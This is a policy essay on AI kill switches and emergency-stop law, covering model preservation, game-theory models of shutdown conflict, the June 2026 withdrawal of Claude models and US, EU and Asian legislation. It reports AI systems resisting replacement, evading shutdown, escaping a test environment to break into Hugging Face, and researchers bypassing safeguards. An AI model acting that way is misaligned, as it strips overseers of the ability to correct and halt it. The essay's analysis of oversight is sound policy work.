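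MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) calls WannaCry the fastest-spreading ransomware in history. WannaCry reached an estimated 3 million to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, or roughly 1% to 7%, because of its kill switch. The stop came too late for many British hospitals but still prevented most of the possible damage. Stopping late is still worthwhile when harm grows with every additional computer. But for a single irreversible act, such as a very large payment, software has to hold the action before it happens.

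WannaCry could not detect the researcher and remove the check from its own code. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by a group of lawyers and technologists, describes a hypothetical AI system that might. The system disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The group thinks a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has since fixed only some of them.

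If a system can defeat its stop control, the control prevents no harm, and the premise about cost fails for that system. The premise still holds for weaker systems that can't defeat theirs. Halting a weaker system after a suspicious incident may also keep its developer from building a stronger one with the same faults. The danger is that a developer would run a system it can't control because the system nominally has a stop control. A developer who suspects that a system could defeat its stop control should keep the control and not run the system.

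### Would halting an AI system wrong it?

The ethical objection is that an AI system may have interests of its own. A being has morally relevant interests if its life can go well or badly in a way that matters for its own sake, as an animal's life goes badly when it feels pain. Nobody knows whether any AI system has such interests. If one did, stopping it might wrong it, and that harm would count against a stop along with the owner's lost time.

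How serious the wrong would be depends on what the stop does.

| Action | What remains | What the system might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The model's weights, the conversation and the job | Time, and perhaps the chance to finish what it was doing |
| End a job | The weights, but perhaps not the conversation | Whatever existed only in that conversation |
| Retire a model | The weights, although the developer no longer offers the model to the public | Further activity, unless the developer runs it again |
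| Delete a model | Nothing, if the developer destroys every copy | Any future it could have had |

A paused system performs no computation, so it presumably can't suffer during the pause. The nearest human comparison is a general anaesthetic. Giving someone one without consent is usually wrong even if she wakes unharmed, because it overrides her wishes about her own body and time. If a system had such wishes, a pointless pause might wrong it slightly. Deletion would be much more serious, for the same reason that a painless death is bad for a person who would otherwise have had a good life.

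It is also unclear whom a shutdown would wrong. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once. If the model is the moral subject, halting one conversation takes almost nothing from it. If each conversation is a separate subject, emergency stops would be a tiny part of the moral problem, because users end vast numbers of conversations every day by closing a window.

Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", and replies that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. This seems right. The police may restrain someone who is attacking a stranger, but they may use only as much force as they need and must justify it afterwards. By the same standard, an operator could pause a dangerous AI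 system that had interests, but would need a much better reason to delete it.

Safety rarely requires deleting a model, because stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The exception is a model so dangerous that its theft would be catastrophic. Even then, deletion may give false comfort, since an outsider can't easily check that no copy remains.

### Keeping retired models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went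 beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories.

Anthropic describes concern for models' welfare as its most speculative reason for keeping old models. It also wants to keep them for research and for users who are attached to them. Another of its reasons bears directly on stop controls, since a model may have less reason to resist retirement if its weights will be kept. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful ones when the test left it no others.

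Storing weights is cheap, but offering an old model to the public costs much more, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Anthropic has still done this once. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In an interview, Claude Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a newsletter, which staff review before publication but don't edit.

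The model also said it was at peace with its retirement. This is weak evidence about its interests because Anthropic both trained and interviewed it, and the company warns that the context can bias such answers. Preserving the model is still a sensible precaution because it costs little and would allow a mistake about its moral status to be corrected.

### When the threat of shutdown causes conflict

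Even people who don't believe that AI systems have interests may have a reason to limit shutdown. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the threat of shutdown could push a capable system with its own goals to fight its owners. They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, "attack" includes shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

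| | People attack | People leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The system attacks** | System 1,000, people 1,000 | System 5,000, people 0 |
| **The system leaves people alone** | System 0, people 5,000 | System 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the system doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

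A legal right not to be permanently shut down or deleted might seem to solve this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people would still make the system work for them, but they would treat it somewhat better. The system would get a payoff of 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from fighting, while people would get 3,500 from making it work for them and 3,000 from leaving it alone. Neither side would have a reason to change its behaviour.

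The solution is fragile, though. If attacking a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to divide. The system needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division works. People also can't credibly promise to honour the right as AI systems become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would instead let such systems make contracts, own property and sue, because trade benefits both sides repeatedly and a war would end it.

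Salib and Goldstein's numbers are assumptions, and they accept that other games might describe the relationship better. They also exclude today's systems, which they consider too weak to compete with people. The main limitation for stop controls is that an attack in their model is meant to be permanent. A clerk who pauses a payments agent for an hour does not retrain or destroy it, although a system that distrusted her might not believe the pause was temporary.

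Removing the stop control wouldn't remove the conflict either, because the owner could still retrain the system, replace it or cut its power. The argument better supports making shutdown less final. Anthropic's promise to keep old weights is a small step in that direction, but nobody outside the company can enforce it, which is the weakness Salib and Goldstein identify.

### Alternatives to a switch

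Critics of built-in shutdown usually propose other measures. CyberScoop recommends mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as well as stronger security and clear liability rules. The Washington Examiner op-ed favours rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Most of these measures would make a stop less necessary or less disruptive, but very few would replace it.

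| Alternative | What it does | Does it replace a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Restrict a system to the actions its job requires | Only if none of those actions can do serious harm |
| Testing and stronger security | Find and repair faults in advance | No, because some faults appear only in use |
| Liability | Gives companies a financial reason to be careful | No, because payment comes after the harm |
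| Staged release | Gives a model to a few users before everyone else | No, because the developer may have to withdraw it |
| Fallback systems | Keep essential services running | No, but they make a stop affordable |
| Not building the system | Prevents all harm by that system | Yes, if nobody else builds it |

Narrow permissions are the most useful of these for ordinary companies. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. An agent that can only read a public timetable hardly needs an emergency stop. But an agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, and a $10,000 limit per payment doesn't prevent it from sending many wrong payments of $9,000. Permissions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Perez observes that OpenAI's safety framework relies on containing a misaligned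 model rather than interrupting it, so it offers little help once containment fails.

Staged release makes the ability to stop more important. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The public got the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Three days after the public release, the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw both. Whether or not the order was justified, a developer needs to be able to withdraw a model if problems appear early, because otherwise staging only slows the release.

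The only complete substitute for being able to stop a system is not building it. Salib and Goldstein think that forbidding dangerous systems until developers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible", but expect political, international and practical obstacles. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should be paused. A ban on future systems would still leave present ones running, and a developer that decided halfway through training that a model was too dangerous to finish would need a way to halt the training and find every copy.

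## Who may order a stop, and what does the law require?

A developer that can halt a model still needs to know who may order it to, and most laws on AI do not specify this. Perez proposes four questions for judging any law on stopping a machine: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone who sees a person in danger may stop the whole machine and needs no expertise to do so. All four questions were hard to answer when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026.

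### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

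What Anthropic could stop was therefore broader than what the government wanted stopped, and a partial ban became a total one.

The Commerce Department gave the order, and Anthropic carried it out. The department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. An executive order on AI security, signed a week earlier, recognised the dangers of advanced models but did not supply a legal basis for the directive or establish who may halt a model.

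The evidence came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic, they had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do much the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not tell which side was right.

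Only the government and Anthropic then judged the evidence, and no law gave independent experts a role in the decision. Anthropic had an interest in keeping its models on sale, and the government did not have to give its reasons. The company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

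Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass, and the government checked it. Officials loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI objected but complied, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

### What the law can stop

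Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping.

| Law | Who may or must act | What stops | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer and its staff; regulators, for systems and models on the market | The deployer's use, or the product's availability | A risk, or a breach of the Act |
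| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | The violation, which may mean the service | A finding that a company broke its safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | The running system | A serious incident |
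| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The provider, then regulators | Illegal content, then the service | Illegal content, then a refusal to correct it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The provider, then regulators | The service | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a fault |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider and its licensee | One licensee's use, within 96 hours | The licensee disables the labels that mark content as AI-made |

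The count depends partly on definitions. Perez included Korea's newer act because a company might have to suspend its service to end a violation, but a stricter definition could exclude it. He left out general powers that can apply to AI, such as export controls, so a government may be able to stop more than the table suggests, with fewer rules on how to do so.

Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it runs. The best-known provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer bring them to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must build in this control. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't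 high-risk, so the Act would not require it to have a stop button.

The National Law Review reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

Article 14 doesn't settle the hardest parts of a stop. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify the order in which to stop the model, the running program and the connected services. Its wording doesn't clearly forbid a provider from installing a button that halts the model but lets requests it has already made go through.

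California nearly adopted a more specific rule. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Including modified versions was sensible because they may keep the original's faults. But the requirement would not have covered copies outside the developer's control, or the bank accounts and databases on which a customer's agent acts.

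None of the laws in force covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding a model, but not halting one that is already running. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside auditors but contains nothing about stopping a system.

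### Who may give the order

Under the EU AI Act, four parties have some authority to stop a system. The deployer's overseer may press the stop button. The deployer must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and then inform the provider and the regulator. The provider must correct a system that breaks the rules, and may have to disable it. National regulators can restrict, withdraw or recall a system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling its use. But no regulator can order an overseer to press the stop button, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

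The European Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a large model on which other companies build their products. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal ordered this way would resemble the American one of June 2026, except that it would have a published legal basis.

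The EU's rules can also give the duty to act to a company that is less able to carry it out. Suppose a recruitment agency puts its own name on another company's system for ranking applicants. The agency becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, although the original company may still run the model on its own servers. The original company must give the agency information and reasonable technical access, but the Act intends this help mainly for certification, not for stopping the system.

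Korea gives its emergency power to far more officials. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient has to comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an official might give a valid order that the company has no means of carrying out. Several agencies could also issue conflicting requests, because the law puts none of them in charge. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the function might work, which suggests that the legal power was created before the engineering had been worked out.

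Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. Perez considers it the most complete national assignment of responsibility in his survey, though it doesn't specify how several companies should halt one agent together.

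### What counts as evidence

Many of these laws leave the regulated company to decide whether it has to stop. Under the EU Act, a deployer judges the risk using the provider's instructions and usually can't inspect the model. Perez finds only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the company's judgment. One is Korea's standard of imminent harm to life or body. The other is a transitional rule in Vietnam that lets officials suspend an older system if they determine that it could cause serious harm.

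California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, define the evidence more precisely but do not provide for a stop. They require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient power to halt the model or ensures that the recipient would understand the report.

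### Whose knowledge counts

The laws mostly rely on what the developer knows. Perez compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents and airlines employ engineers who can challenge the aircraft manufacturer. A bank that uses an AI model may notice a fault before the developer does, but it can do little more than stop using the model and report the problem.

Members of the public have even less influence. Someone affected by a high-risk system in the EU can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in a decision, and can complain to a regulator, which only has to take the complaint into account. These rights are adequate for a person who wants a bank to reconsider a loan, but of little use to someone who has noticed an agent repeatedly sending the same wrong payment and wants it stopped immediately.

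Employees may be the best source of independent evidence about a developer. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections make a warning more likely to reach an official, but they do not give officials in either state the power to act on it.

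### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would link evidence to a power to stop an AI system. Perez notes that no earlier American proposal would have let officials intervene in an AI system while it is running.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer one to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses, and the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

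Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would stop the model on its own servers, and Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would not create a button in a government building.

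An emergency order would work as follows.

1. The department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. It orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
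4. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that just met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold would owe an amount equal to that revenue in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

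Four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside structured testing: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The threshold for deaths and damage is high, and the harm must already have happened. But the definition of loss of control is very broad and includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstood a request and reorganized the wrong folder. The proportionality requirement would limit how officials could respond to such a trivial case, but a narrower definition would be a better safeguard.

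The bill would probably not have authorised the June 2026 order. Amazon's researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and nothing on record suggests that the model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so officials could use them again and avoid the bill's rules on proportionality and review.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

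Lieu and his co-sponsor, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons why the bill might not cover that intrusion. The intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The exclusion for testing is the more serious problem. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of an evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's live systems were not one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

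Under the bill's text, a company is covered only if it offers a system to others, but a system qualifies by its training cost alone. OpenAI could therefore be covered because of its established products, and an order could then include a costly model that it was still testing. The fact that one model in the incident was unreleased may therefore matter less than Broadband Breakfast suggests. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public.

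Even with a perfectly drafted definition, the bill would have been too slow, because it would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had begun on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that somebody had taken control of one of its internal services, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off the intruders. The bill could still have helped afterwards, when OpenAI was looking for the remaining copies of the models, because an outside body would have checked that the company had found them all.

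### Congress in December 2026

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but developers rather than officials would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

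Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Thresholds like those in the House bill would resolve much of his concern, since they exclude most ordinary software. Paul proposed a committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators support it.

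Neither bill had become law by early December. In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House from January.

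Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both totals are well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety in the House, so a kill-switch bill could attract some Republican votes. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include, and that President Trump had bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

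Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties. One of its two sponsors now wants to keep stricter state laws. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal power to stop AI systems, states could not easily add one to their reporting rules.

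### Matching authority to knowledge and speed

No single party has the knowledge, the speed and the reach to make every decision about stopping.

| | What it usually knows | What it can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the job should achieve | Her own job | Seconds, if she is watching |
| Deployer | Which accounts the agent uses, and complaints from staff and customers | All its own agents | Minutes, if someone is on duty |
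| Developer | Test results, the model's internals and patterns across customers | The model, for one customer or for all | Minutes to hours; Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026 |
| Government | What companies report, and intelligence they may not have | Whatever the law lets it order companies to stop | Usually days, because it needs evidence and a company to carry out the order |

Whoever is closest to the harm should be able to order a narrow stop, and wider stops should require more evidence. A clerk should be able to pause her payments agent on suspicion alone. Her employer should need somewhat more evidence to halt every agent in the company, and a developer should need more still to cut off all its customers. A government order is best reserved for cases where a company won't act, doesn't know its system is doing harm, or controls only part of what has to stop.

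A stop often requires several companies to act together. When a worm called Conficker spread between computers in 2008, security firms and internet registries contained it through a voluntary group that could not compel its members to act. Perez doubts that voluntary cooperation would be enough for AI agents. He would require everyone who controls part of an agent's operation to maintain a way of stopping it, and to agree on an interruption plan before anyone deploys the agent. He would also let a government agency order cloud companies and similar firms to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent.

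The plan is the more practical of these proposals. A cloud company often can't tell one customer's harmful agent from its legitimate work, so an emergency order might force it to shut down far more than the agency intended. A plan made beforehand could list which accounts and servers belong to each agent and who must confirm that they have stopped.

### Rules for restarting

Perez found no law in force that specifies who may let a stopped AI system run again, or on what evidence. The closest provisions cover only parts of this question. China's 2026 measures require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the records, which investigators would need before a restart. Vietnamese officials can require a company to have its system reassessed. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that did not pass, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second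 apparent crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator reviewed the exchange. The bill did set a condition for restarting, but the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

The AI Kill Switch Act also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it, though it would require the company to preserve the model. A shutdown could therefore continue until the department withdrew the order or a court intervened, even after the company had repaired the fault.

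Aviation regulators have handled this better. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, on condition that airlines installed new software and retrained their pilots. The regulator published those conditions, so airlines and passengers could see what had changed.

Perez recommends that every emergency order on AI include the reasons for it, the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Under such a rule, the directive of June 2026 would have named the bypass that Anthropic had to fix and the body that would test the repair, and it would have expired on a fixed date unless the Commerce Department justified it again.
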